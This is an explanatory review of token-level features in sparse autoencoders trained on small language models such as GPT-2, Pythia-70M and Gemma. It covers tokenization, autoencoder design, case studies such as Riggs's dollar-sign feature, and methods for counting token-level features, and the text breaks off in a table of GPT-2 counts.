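# Token-level features in sparse autoencoders: which ones are learned and how well they can be explained

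## Tokens, activations and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into parts a person can name, called features. A typical autoencoder has many thousands of features, of which perhaps a few dozen are active at any point in a text. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as a language or a topic. In small language models, a large share of features stand for something simpler, such as a particular word, a letter, a word fragment, or the word "the" in one kind of writing. Whether these token-level features are as easy to explain as their reputation suggests depends a good deal on how text is fed into the model.

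### How a tokenizer cuts text

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list (the vocabulary), and gives the model each token's number in that list. Most tokenizers in current open models are based on byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way of handling other words.

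The algorithm builds its vocabulary from sample text. It starts with single characters, then repeatedly counts every adjacent pair and merges the most frequent one into a new symbol, for as many merges as the designer wants. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to the end-of-word marker, because two of the four words end that way. Later merges produce "lo", then "low", then "er" at the end of a word. The finished tokenizer splits "lower", which is not among the four words, into "low" and "er".

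In real text, the merges for a frequent word continue until the whole word is a single token, as with "the". A rarer word stays in pieces, which follow frequency rather than grammar. The tokenizer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, splits " Pattern" into " P" and "attern". In most of these vocabularies a leading space is part of the token, so " w" and "w" have different numbers. The features also reflect quirks of the tokenizer. For example, the same tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so a lone "8" is already evidence that the next character is not a digit.

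Newer tokenizers mostly start from the 256 byte values, so they can encode any string. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, so a word that is split into several tokens in one model may be a single token in another.

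Token numbers don't encode spelling, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, uses this to explain why language models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Models still learn some spelling during training. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) reviews the earlier evidence. Kaushal and Mahowald found in 2022 that a classifier can predict which characters a token contains from its vector, and does so better with larger models. Hiraoka and Okazaki found in 2024 that the vectors reflect token length and substrings but allow only limited reconstruction of the exact spelling. A feature for "words starting with L" needs information that isn't in the input, unlike a feature for the word "dog", which can rely on the token number.

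### What happens at one position

The model first looks up the embedding for each token number, a vector with 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector for each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one and adds a mixture of their information to the current token's vector. The MLP works on each position separately. It projects the vector onto a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a function that pushes negative values to zero or close to it, and projects the result back into the stream. Pythia-70M, a very small research model, has 2,048 neurons in each layer.

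So the vector for "bank" starts out the same beside a river as beside a deposit, and the two drift apart as attention brings in the neighbours (Barolo uses this example too). In the models at issue here the traffic runs one way only. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, write the point as

$$A(\mathbf{x})_i = A(\mathbf{x}_{\le i})_i ,$$

where $A(\mathbf{x})_i$ is the activation at position $i$ of the text $\mathbf{x}$. Whatever the model computes at a position is a function of that token and the ones before it. How many of the earlier ones matter much is an empirical question, and the answer turns out to be "often not many", which is a large part of why token-level features are so common.

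### The autoencoder

Reading these vectors one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with directions overlapping slightly. The overlap causes little interference if most features are inactive most of the time. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover these directions.

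Take the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token position, from the residual stream or from the MLP neurons. The encoder computes one number for each feature:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

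Each feature therefore has two vectors. Its row in the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it fires, and when it fires, it adds its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, and the two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constant offsets. Designers normally set the number of features, called the dictionary size, well above the length of $\mathbf{x}$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons.

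Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the autoencoder can reconstruct its input without separating it into distinct features. If $\alpha$ is too high, the autoencoder loses information because the penalty keeps too many features inactive. Researchers usually summarize the resulting sparsity with L0, the average number of features active on one token.

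This basic design is the ReLU autoencoder, whose penalty holds every activation somewhat below the value that would give the best reconstruction. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, so L0 is always $k$. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own threshold and lets activations above it through at full size. BatchTopK loosens TopK by applying the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

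The loss does not measure meaning or what the language model later does with the vector. Training also reconstructs one token's state at a time, which *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues makes autoencoders favour surface-level features. The learned features have no names. Each is a pair of vectors with an index, and any description of it in words is an interpretation of the texts on which it fires.

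### A worked case

Riggs (2023), in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a decomposition small enough to write out in full. He trained an autoencoder on the MLP neurons of layer 2 in Pythia-70M, 2,048 numbers per token, and ran the text " Let u be f(8). Let w" through the model. At the last token, " w", almost every feature was at zero and two were strongly active:

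$$\mathbf{x} \approx 4\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{letter w}} + 7\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{Let [w/x/n/p]}}$$

Both $\mathbf{d}$ vectors contain 2,048 numbers and stay fixed once training ends. The values 4 and 7 are specific to this token in this sentence. A " w" elsewhere would have different values, possibly zero for the second feature.

The letter feature depends only on the current token. The other feature fires on any of several letters, but only when "Let" comes just before. The MLP works on one position at a time, so attention in an earlier layer must already have carried the information about "Let" forward. Neither feature is obviously related to $u$ or f(8).

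Even here, the labels are open to some doubt. "Let w" rarely occurs outside mathematics, so "a variable being introduced in a mathematical text" would fit nearly the same examples as "a letter after Let", although the first label sounds more abstract and the second more like a string match. Deciding between them requires texts that fit only one of the labels, such as a definition that introduces a variable without "Let".

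Riggs offers this early case as an illustration. To test whether such features were more than accidents of one training run, he compared two separately trained dictionaries. He counted a feature as probably real if the other dictionary contained a nearly parallel decoder vector, which gave the figure of 600. He later reported that some features without a close match looked meaningful too.

### From token-level to abstract

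A token-level feature is one whose firing can be predicted from the text of the current token, alone or with a few tokens before it. An abstract feature fires on a meaning or function that can be worded in many ways. Most of the interesting features are between these two types.

Single-token features are nearest the token end. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines them as firing on one vocabulary item "and its morphological variants". Letter features and substring features also depend on the current token alone, but they group many tokens by a shared letter or run of letters. Features like the "Let" one also depend on one or two earlier tokens. Token-in-context features come next, and depend on both the token and the kind of text it appears in. Bricken and colleagues found one for "the" in mathematical prose, and it may take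 a whole paragraph to tell that the prose is mathematical. Pure context features fire throughout one kind of text, whatever the word. Features for a category of things are further along, and features for an idea with no fixed vocabulary are at the far end.

Anthropic's interpretability team drew up a five-step scale of this sort for scoring features by hand, with an example for each step:

| Score | Kind of feature | Example |
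|---|---|---|
| 1 | One token | the token "(" |
| 2 | One word across languages or spellings | mentions of dog |
| 3 | A phrase, a category or sentence structure | website URLs |
| 4 | High-level semantic structure | return statements in code |
| 5 | Diverse contexts with a unifying theme | feelings of togetherness |

The scale measures complexity, which is not quite the same as distance from the surface of the text. For example, it is unclear where the scale would place a feature that fires on every word starting with L. The feature depends only on the current token, but it covers thousands of vocabulary items that share only their first letter. A "mentions of dog" feature, by contrast, covers few words, and they have no shared spelling once it extends to other languages.

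These definitions concern what makes a feature fire, but a feature can also be token-like in its effect on the model's prediction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared features' vectors with the model's input and output vocabularies. In Llama-3.1-8B, early-layer features mostly respond to input tokens, while many late-layer features make particular output tokens more likely. The Gemma-2 models do not show this division, as expected, because they use one matrix for both vocabularies. Below, "token-level" refers to the input side unless otherwise stated.

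### The models and dictionaries that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a few small models (up to about three billion parameters), because researchers can train or download autoencoders for every layer. Pythia-70M, the larger Pythia-1.4B and the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues appear often. Public collections of autoencoders cover the other models, and anyone can browse their individual features on the website Neuronpedia. The table gives the versions that Cho and colleagues analysed, with two larger models for comparison.

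| Model | Parameters | Layers | Residual stream | Autoencoders | Type | Features per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | res-jb | ReLU | 24,576 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | 26 | 1,152 | GemmaScope | JumpReLU | 16,384 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 26 | 2,304 | GemmaScope | JumpReLU | 16,384 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 42 | 3,584 | GemmaScope | JumpReLU | 16,384 |
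| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | LlamaScope | TopK | 32,768 |

The Gemma and Llama rows in this table differ in model, tokenizer and training data as well as in autoencoder, as Cho and colleagues point out, so a difference in their features could come from any of these.

All the work on these dictionaries concerns which token-level features training produces and whether they are easier to explain than abstract ones. There is good reason to expect that single-token features are easier, because a researcher can mechanically check a label like "fires on dog" against the vocabulary, which isn't possible for "feelings of togetherness". A label like "words starting with L" looks just as easy to check, but it may still be wrong, and researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether the feature fires on all those words and only those.

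## The kinds of token-level feature found in small models

Researchers have examined only a few token-level features closely by hand. For most others, the evidence is a short label that a second language model wrote after reading passages on which the feature fires. Together, these examples give a fair picture of token-level features, though some are much better established than others.

### Whole words

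Many features fire on a single word. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7 and used another language model to label the features. Their examples include features for the word "lock", variations of the word "dig" and the surname "Gordon".

Cho and colleagues test automatically whether one word dominates the 20 tokens on which a feature fires most strongly. The test strips any leading space, ignores capitals and groups inflected forms with the same stem, so the separate vocabulary entries "lock", " lock" and " Lock" count as one word, along with "locks". The researchers also require a complete word with a space before it, so a feature that fires only on the fragment "attern" doesn't qualify.

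Most of these features are for ordinary vocabulary. Among about 26,600 single-token features from six models, Cho and colleagues classed 52 per cent as content nouns, 8.4 per cent as proper nouns and 4.6 per cent as function words such as "the". Numbers and digits made up less than 1 per cent. The features also rarely overlap. For any two, both fire at less than a thousandth of the positions where at least one does. A feature for "lock" should therefore not fire on almost all other words that have their own single-token feature.

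The automatic labels are often vaguer than this. The full label for the "Gordon" feature also mentions "related proper nouns", and the one for "dig" mentions related actions. If the features fire on those things, they aren't single-token features. But the extra words could be padding, and the only way to tell is to check the activations.

When Bricken and colleagues trained very small dictionaries on their one-layer model, they found many single-token features, each of which seemed to fire on every instance of its token. One fires on " P" where it is the first piece of a longer word, as in " P" followed by "attern". It responds to that one vocabulary entry, so it should not fire on a P-word that the tokenizer keeps whole. Someone looking through its top examples could easily mistake it for a feature for words starting with P.

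### Punctuation, digits and formatting

Bricken and colleagues label their features by model, dictionary and position, so A/0/358 is feature 358 in dictionary 0 of model A. Dictionary 0 has 512 features, dictionary 1 has 4,096 and dictionary 2 has 16,384. All three decompose the model's only MLP layer.

Feature A/0/358 fires on underscores in programming names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Another feature, A/0/207, fires on the capitalised pieces between the underscores. Each makes the tokens that activate the other more likely, so the two alternate along the name. Another feature responds to "<" in HTML. Some features respond to how a word is written, regardless of which word it is. A/0/317 fires on text in all capitals, and A/0/508 fires on title case. These cover thousands of different tokens, but a short script could check for these patterns.

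Base64 is a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. Dictionary 0 has one feature for it, which seems to fire on every token of such a string. Dictionary 1 has three, including one that fires more on letters and one that fires more on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the way the tokenizer joins digits, since the token after a lone digit can't be another digit.

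The remaining base64 feature, A/1/1544, had no visible rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This led the researchers to decode its other top examples, where they found stretches of ordinary text, which they did not find for the letter and digit features. The feature fires on base64 that encodes readable text. So a feature that seems to respond to arbitrary strings can follow a rule that a person would never see by reading them.

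Formatting features appear in deeper models too. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from Anthropic, lists features from the MLP layers of an eight-layer model, including features for a colon in news headings (layer 3), a newline before another newline in historical texts (layer 5) and LaTeX's mathematics mode (layer 7). The list isn't a random sample, because the team was looking for features relevant to safety. The team compares its labels to a biologist's field notes.

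### Letters

One of the GPT-2 layer 7 feature labels from Gerasimov and colleagues is for words starting with "L", in upper or lower case. According to the label, the feature should fire on "lemon", "Lagos" and "legal" but not on "melon". It relies on spelling that the model has learned. Such features often don't fire on all the words they should.

Riggs also calls the "w" feature he found in Pythia-70M a letter feature, but in his example it fires on " w" as a variable name. The letter is the whole token there, so the model can detect it without information about spelling. Anthropic's eight-layer model also has a feature for repeated letters, in layer 7.

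Searching by label is an unreliable way to find features for the first letter of a word. On Neuronpedia, feature 8806 at layer 4 of GPT-2 small has two automatic labels, "words related to letters, like the alphabet character" and "references to letters and written characters". The tokens it promotes most include " letters", "letter", "Letter" and " Cipher". These tokens suggest that the feature represents the word or topic "letter" rather than the first letters of words.

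### Fragments and cut words

Gerasimov and colleagues give many labels for parts of words. In GPT-2 layer 7, these labels include "Tor", "Tro" and "wr" at the start of words, "-el" at the end, and "cran", as in "cranberries" and "cranium". Some labels combine a word fragment with a topic, such as "br" followed by "on" or "o" in medical and anatomical text.

A label like "Tor at the start of words" fits two different features. It could be a single-token feature that fires only on the fragment "Tor", which the tokenizer may produce when it splits a rare word. Or it could be a feature that fires on many tokens beginning with those letters, including whole words, which again requires information about spelling. If "Toronto" has its own token, running it through the model would help to tell the two apart, because only the second feature should fire on it.

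The "cran" label describes "cran" *followed by a letter*, but a feature firing on "cran" can't depend on what comes after it. Either the feature fires on the later token, with "cran" as context, or "followed by a letter" describes what usually comes after "cran" in text and is not a condition for the feature to fire.

Other labels are poor. One is for partial words with double letters in the middle, but five of its seven examples, including "Phys" and "Coleman", have no double letter. Another lists "wa", "por", "po" and similar combinations, which suggests that the labelling model found no single rule. All these labels come from the better part of the set, where a judge used the label to decide whether the feature was active in each of a small number of new passages and was right for more than 70 per cent of them.

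Some features seem to complete words that the tokenizer has split. Riggs found that feature 1580 in the layer 2 MLP of Pythia-70M affects only the model's prediction right after "rom", where the next token might be "berg" (as in "Bromberg") or "eters" (as in "barometers"). The feature fires more strongly if a meaningful word comes before. It had no close match in his second dictionary, which by his own test makes it less certain to be a real feature, although he thought it clearly looked like one.

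Some features fire on part of a single character. Hebrew and Arabic letters take two bytes each in UTF-8, and the tokenizer often splits them into one token per byte. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, feature A/1/1016 fires on the first byte of most Hebrew letters and predicts the byte that completes them. For Arabic, one feature fires on the first token of a split character and another fires on the last.

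Neuronpedia's label for feature 25589 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, "occurrences of specific letters or characters in a text", may be misleading. The ten tokens the feature promotes most all consist of bytes that can only come after the first byte of a multi-byte character. One is the pair of bytes that completes a euro sign. Promoted tokens are evidence of how a feature affects the prediction and don't directly show when it fires, but these make it unlikely that the feature is for the letters of ordinary English words.

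### Bigrams and longer sequences

A bigram feature activates only when one particular token comes before the current one. Riggs's "Let" feature, which fires on a single-letter variable name after "Let", is an example. Another is an "and I" feature that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found in a one-layer model while replicating the work of Bricken and colleagues. On this description, neither "I" at the start of a sentence nor "and" before some other word should activate it.

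Longer sequences also have features. A/2/12310 predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Attention alone could in principle do this by using the earlier tokens to promote the right continuation, but the model also uses its MLP. In their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a series of features that together reproduce part of a stock phrase from software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The model probably saw this phrase many times in training, and the features seem to reflect memorisation of it. Bricken and colleagues were surprised that a layer with only 512 neurons had room for something so narrow.

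Some features in this group may be abstract rather than token-level. GPT-2 layer 7 has a feature for the phrase "so as to", but its label also covers "similar constructions indicating purpose or intent". The feature is token-level if it fires only on those three words in order, but if it also fires on "in order that" and "with a view to", it is a feature for purpose, and a search for the string would miss many of its activations.

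### The dollar sign in Pythia-70M

It can take several tests to find what triggers a feature, even one that seems to respond to a single symbol. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs ran such tests on feature 52 in the layer 2 MLP of Pythia-70M. The feature had a nearly exact match in his second dictionary, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the two decoder vectors (1 would mean the same direction).

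He ran 500,000 tokens through the model and looked at the passages where the feature activated most strongly. They contained dollar signs, which the typesetting language LaTeX uses to open and close mathematical formulas. In the top example, the feature activated at 3.5 on the first opening dollar sign and 5 on the second, but did not fire on the closing ones.

He then removed the context one token at a time, reran the model, and recorded the activation at the last position. Without the final " $", the last token was " all" and the activation was zero. Removing ")$", the end of an earlier formula, reduced the activation on the final dollar sign from 5 to 3.5. Removing words such as "where", "let" and "for" had a similar effect. No removal increased the activation by more than 0.08. So the dollar sign is necessary, and mathematical language before it makes the feature fire more strongly.

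Top examples can make a feature look simpler than it is, because it may respond to one thing at high activations and something else at low ones. Riggs therefore sampled passages from the whole range of activations, some between 1 and 2, some between 2 and 3, and so on. Nearly all were LaTeX. One passage with an activation of 0.14 was about a "$ 100 billion tariff", so the feature might respond to money as well as mathematics.

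To separate the two, he wrote his own sentences. Including the word "sold" made the activation drop immediately, while combining several mathematical words increased it. To avoid relying only on words he had picked himself, he also put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the text " for all $". The tokens that raised the activation most contained closing LaTeX dollar signs, although he couldn't explain all of them. Only 97 tokens lowered it, and the strongest of these were mostly about money. A similar test with the word " tree" also fitted the LaTeX reading.

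In one test that did not fit the other results, Riggs gave the model single tokens with no context, and only the most activating token made sense for a LaTeX feature. He suspected that this was because one-token texts are unlike anything the model normally processes. This explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after seeing the result. He proposed restricting future tests to text to which the model assigns high probability.

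On this evidence, the best description of the feature is an opening dollar sign in mathematical text. Words about money suppress the feature, so "dollar sign" alone would be wrong, as would "mathematics" alone, since the activation on " all" was zero. The evidence for this one feature is good, but Riggs chose it as a case study and spent about two minutes on each of the other 69 on his list of best-matched features. He also didn't measure how many opening dollar signs the feature misses.

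### "The" in a hundred kinds of text

The dollar feature is a token-in-context feature, and there are a great many of these. Some are easy to understand. The word "die" is an article in German and a verb or noun in English, so a model has good reason to represent the two separately. Anthropic's list for the eight-layer model has a comma between an "if" clause and its result, and "called" spoken in anger. (The team describes both as "single-token", meaning that they fire on one token, but they fire only in some of the places where it occurs.)

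Bricken and colleagues unexpectedly found that one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. They saw the same with "a", "of" and the full stop.

It is unclear why the model would need a separate feature for "the" in physics papers, since it could combine a feature for "the" with one for physics. Bricken and colleagues call this combination a compositional code, and the use of a separate feature for each pairing a local code. Fifty common words in a hundred kinds of text would need 5,000 features in a local code but only 150 in a compositional one.

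One possible explanation is that the model uses a compositional code and the autoencoder hides it. The training penalty favors fewer active features, and a local code has one active where a compositional code has two. In that case, a better training method might recover separate features for "the" and for physics.

The other explanation is that the model really does treat the pairing as a unit, and Bricken and colleagues think this is at least partly true. Their argument is about the next word. A model gives every candidate token $t$ a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, each feature's contribution to the scores is roughly additive, so separate features for "the" and physics would give

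$$s(t) = s_{\text{the}}(t) + s_{\text{physics}}(t).$$

The physics term promotes "Lagrangian" by the same amount after "the" as after "we". A feature for "the" in physics text adds a third term, $s_{\text{the, physics}}(t)$, which can sharpen the model's predictions by promoting words that follow "the" in physics more often than the first two terms alone would imply.

The features in larger dictionaries do have specific predictions. A/0/341, for "the" in mathematical prose generally, promotes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The 16,384-feature dictionary has a "the" feature for machine learning that promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup") and one for gravitation and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian", "spacetime"). We would expect this from the argument, but it doesn't rule out the compositional code, because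 adding a "the" feature to an algebra feature would also promote "subgroup". To settle this, someone would have to show that the combined feature predicts words that the sum of the two separate features does not.

### Trigger or prediction?

These features also look less strange when they are described by what they predict. Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in a one-layer model can be described either by the text that makes it fire or by the next tokens it makes more likely. A/0/341 fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, but it also fires on "special" and "this". Those two would be mistakes if the feature represented the word "the", but they fit a feature that predicts a mathematical noun phrase, because all three words can come before one.

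Feature A/1/1078 is a good test because its trigger seems an odd thing for a model to single out. The automatic label describes it as a feature for the word "the", especially in writing on materials science. The feature promotes tokens including " magnetic", " coupling", "electron" and " scattering". In terms of its output, it is active when the model is about to predict a technical noun phrase of this kind, which is ordinary for a language model.

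If the feature responds to the word "the" itself, it should fire on nothing else, but if it predicts the noun phrase that follows, it should also fire on other words that can introduce the same phrases. It does sometimes fire on " each" and " with" in similar passages, which favours the second description. Its top examples are still full of "the", but we would expect that under either description, because "the" is the most common word in that position and the training data contain a lot of scientific writing. This is an informal observation about one feature, and a proper test would count how often it fires before such noun phrases when they don't follow "the".

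Other features also suggest a link to predicting what comes next. Larger dictionaries have separate features for "the" and "a" in technical writing, and slightly different noun phrases follow these two words. Anthropic's label "newline before another newline" makes sense as a prediction but not as a literal description of a trigger, because the second newline comes after the feature fires.

Describing a feature by the tokens it promotes has limits, because the list is mostly noise below the first few entries. Bricken and colleagues compared two separately trained one-layer models and found a feature in each that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated. Only the full stop, which comes next in these citations, scored high in both.

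Depth is a bigger problem for next-token descriptions. The one-layer model's MLP is the last step before the output, so its features act on the prediction almost directly, but a feature in the middle of a deeper model can also act through the layers after it. Riggs multiplied the dollar feature's vector by the model's output matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, and got no meaningful tokens. The same was true of the ten features with the closest matches across his dictionaries. In Anthropic's eight-layer model, the last layer's features resemble those of the one-layer model in that they often fire on single tokens and predict plausible next ones. The more abstract features are in earlier layers. So next-token descriptions work well for late features like the many versions of "the", but the only description anyone has found for the dollar feature in layer 2 is its trigger.

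The table orders the kinds of feature by how much earlier text they need. In the last column, only the dollar feature's dependence on context was tested directly, by removing tokens. The other entries follow from the descriptions of what triggers each feature.

| Kind | What makes it fire | Example | Preceding tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | One word, with its capitalised and spaced forms | "Gordon" (GPT-2, layer 7) | None |
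| Letter | Words with a given letter in a given place | Words starting with "L" (GPT-2, layer 7) | None, if the letter is in the current token |
| Substring | Words that share a run of letters | "cran" (GPT-2, layer 7) | None, or the earlier pieces of the same word |
| Cut word or character | The first part of something unfinished | "rom" before "berg" (Pythia-70M, layer 2) | None, but a word in front strengthens it |
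| Punctuation, digits and formatting | A symbol, a digit or a style of writing | Underscores in names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE (one-layer model) | None for capitals, a few for symbols in code |
| Bigram or longer sequence | Particular tokens in a fixed order | "Let" and then "w" (Pythia-70M, layer 2) | One, or several for a stock phrase |
| Token-in-context | One token in one kind of text | Opening "$" in mathematics (Pythia-70M, layer 2); "the" in mathematics (one-layer model) | A few, up to a paragraph |

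## How many features are token-level, and what changes the number

Estimates of the share of token-level features in GPT-2 small range from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent, even though they all come from the same public collection of autoencoders, res-jb. They differ mainly because their tests count different things as token-level. The tests also account for some of the reported effects of layer, model size and training method.

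### Gap, purity and complete words

Besides checking whether one word dominates a feature's 20 strongest tokens, Cho and colleagues measure how far the top token stands out:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Here $v_1$ is the highest activation and $v_2$ the second highest. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that a single word fills:

$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}$$

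where $t_i$ is the text of the $i$-th token without its leading space or capitals. A single-token feature needs a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a complete word, with a leading space, as its top token.

In an invented example, a feature's strongest activation is 8.0, on " lock", and its second strongest is 5.2, on " Lock". Its gap is (8.0 − 5.2)/8.0 = 0.35, which is large enough to pass. Of its 20 places, eight go to "lock" with varying capitalization and spacing, five go to "locks", "locked" and "locking", and seven go to words like "key" and "bolt". The formula as printed gives a purity of 8/20 = 0.4, and the feature fails. But the researchers' code also groups inflected forms, which raises the purity to 13/20 = 0.65. The top token starts with a space, so the feature passes.

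If the activation on " Lock" were 7.0 instead of 5.2, the gap would fall to 0.125 and the feature would fail, even though it would fire on exactly the same words. Yet a feature that treats " lock" and " Lock" alike is, if anything, a better "lock" feature. The complete-word rule checks only for a space in front, so it accepts the token " P" in " Pattern" but rejects "Lock" at the start of a line.

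The features that pass in practice often cover a family of related words. One of the examples from GPT-2 small is a "Parks" feature with a gap of 0.38 and a purity of 0.64, and its strongest activations include "parking" and "Recreation". Another covers "Egyptian", "Egypt" and "Egyptians". (A purity of 0.64 isn't a multiple of 1/20, so the code probably differs from the formula in some other way too.)

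This activation test works badly on some autoencoders, so Cho and colleagues also use a decoder test, which needs no text. It computes the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, then takes the gap between the two highest cosines. A feature passes if its gap is in the top 1 per cent for its layer and its highest cosine is above 0.2. The decoder test therefore can't identify more than 1 per cent of a layer's features as single-token, even if the layer has more.

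### Running single tokens through the model

Dooms and Wilhelm test features by running GPT-2 on each token in its vocabulary, preceded only by a beginning-of-text marker, and recording which features activate strongly. A feature that responds to only a few of the roughly 50,000 tokens is probably there to reconstruct those tokens.

In the layer 8 dictionary, 76 per cent of features fired on at least one token by itself. When these responses were used to predict which tokens activate each feature, the top token matched for 39 per cent of the features that fired, and at least one token matched for 66 per cent. The other 24 per cent of features did not fire on any single token. Some of these need a short phrase, but a minority of layer 8 features also did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. On manual inspection, these looked more semantic.

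This test is more lenient than the gap test because each feature has 50,000 chances to respond. A feature for mathematical prose, for example, might well fire on " theorem" alone. One-token texts are also unnatural input, as Riggs suspected when he tested his dollar feature.

Dooms and Wilhelm also hand-labelled the first 21 features in the dictionary, rather than choosing good examples. Nine respond to a single token, including "told", "example" and "recipe" (with its plural). Four respond to a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Three depend on a pair of tokens, such as whatever follows "sorry" or "apologize". The remaining five involve more context or had no clear explanation. Nine out of 21 is 43 per cent, but with so few features the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 60 per cent.

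### Comparing weights with the vocabulary

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng use only the weights of the autoencoder and the language model. They multiply each feature's two vectors by the model's two vocabulary matrices:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_E^{\,i} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{enc}}^{\,i}\, W_E^{\top}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}_U^{\,i} = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\, W_U$$

The first product, the encoder projection, compares the feature's encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{enc}}^{\,i}$ with the embedding of every token. A high score means the token's embedding points along the encoder vector, so the token tends to activate the feature. The second product, the decoder projection, is the logit lens applied to the rescaled decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix. A high score here means the feature makes the model more likely to output the token.

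Either projection gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Liu and Deng count a feature as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens rather than spread over the top hundred. Despite the name, many of these features are close to token-level. Examples from Gemma-2-9B include one for "Ex", "ex" and "EX", one for "your" in several languages, and one for "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". A feature for freezers, ice and cold also meets the criteria, but it is more abstract.

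The scores vary smoothly, so the criteria have no natural cut-off. Liu and Deng therefore set each cut-off at the median of one layer, which means half the features in that layer pass the criterion by construction. For the decoder projection, this layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model. The average share of token-level features across layers is 24.0 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, but it depends heavily on the cut-offs. Moving them from the 25th percentile to the 75th reduces the share from about 50 per cent to 10 per cent in both models.

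The ranking of layers by number of token-level features hardly changes with the cut-off. For the decoder projection, the ranking at every cut-off in that range has a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking at the median. So this test is much better suited to comparing layers than to estimating how common token-level features are.

The researchers also asked a language model whether a feature's top five tokens shared one meaning, and its answers agreed closely with the criteria (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they only tested features that pass all three criteria or fail all three. This left out the borderline features, whose classification depends most on the exact cut-offs.

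### Why the counts for GPT-2 small differ

Cho and colleagues counted token-level features in GPT-2 small at several settings of the activation test. Their counts cover all 12 layers, which have 294,912 features in total, but they calculated their percentages out of 24,576, the number in a single layer. The last column of the table gives percentages of the full total.

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Leading space required | Features found | Divided by one layer | Divided by all 12 layers |
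|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
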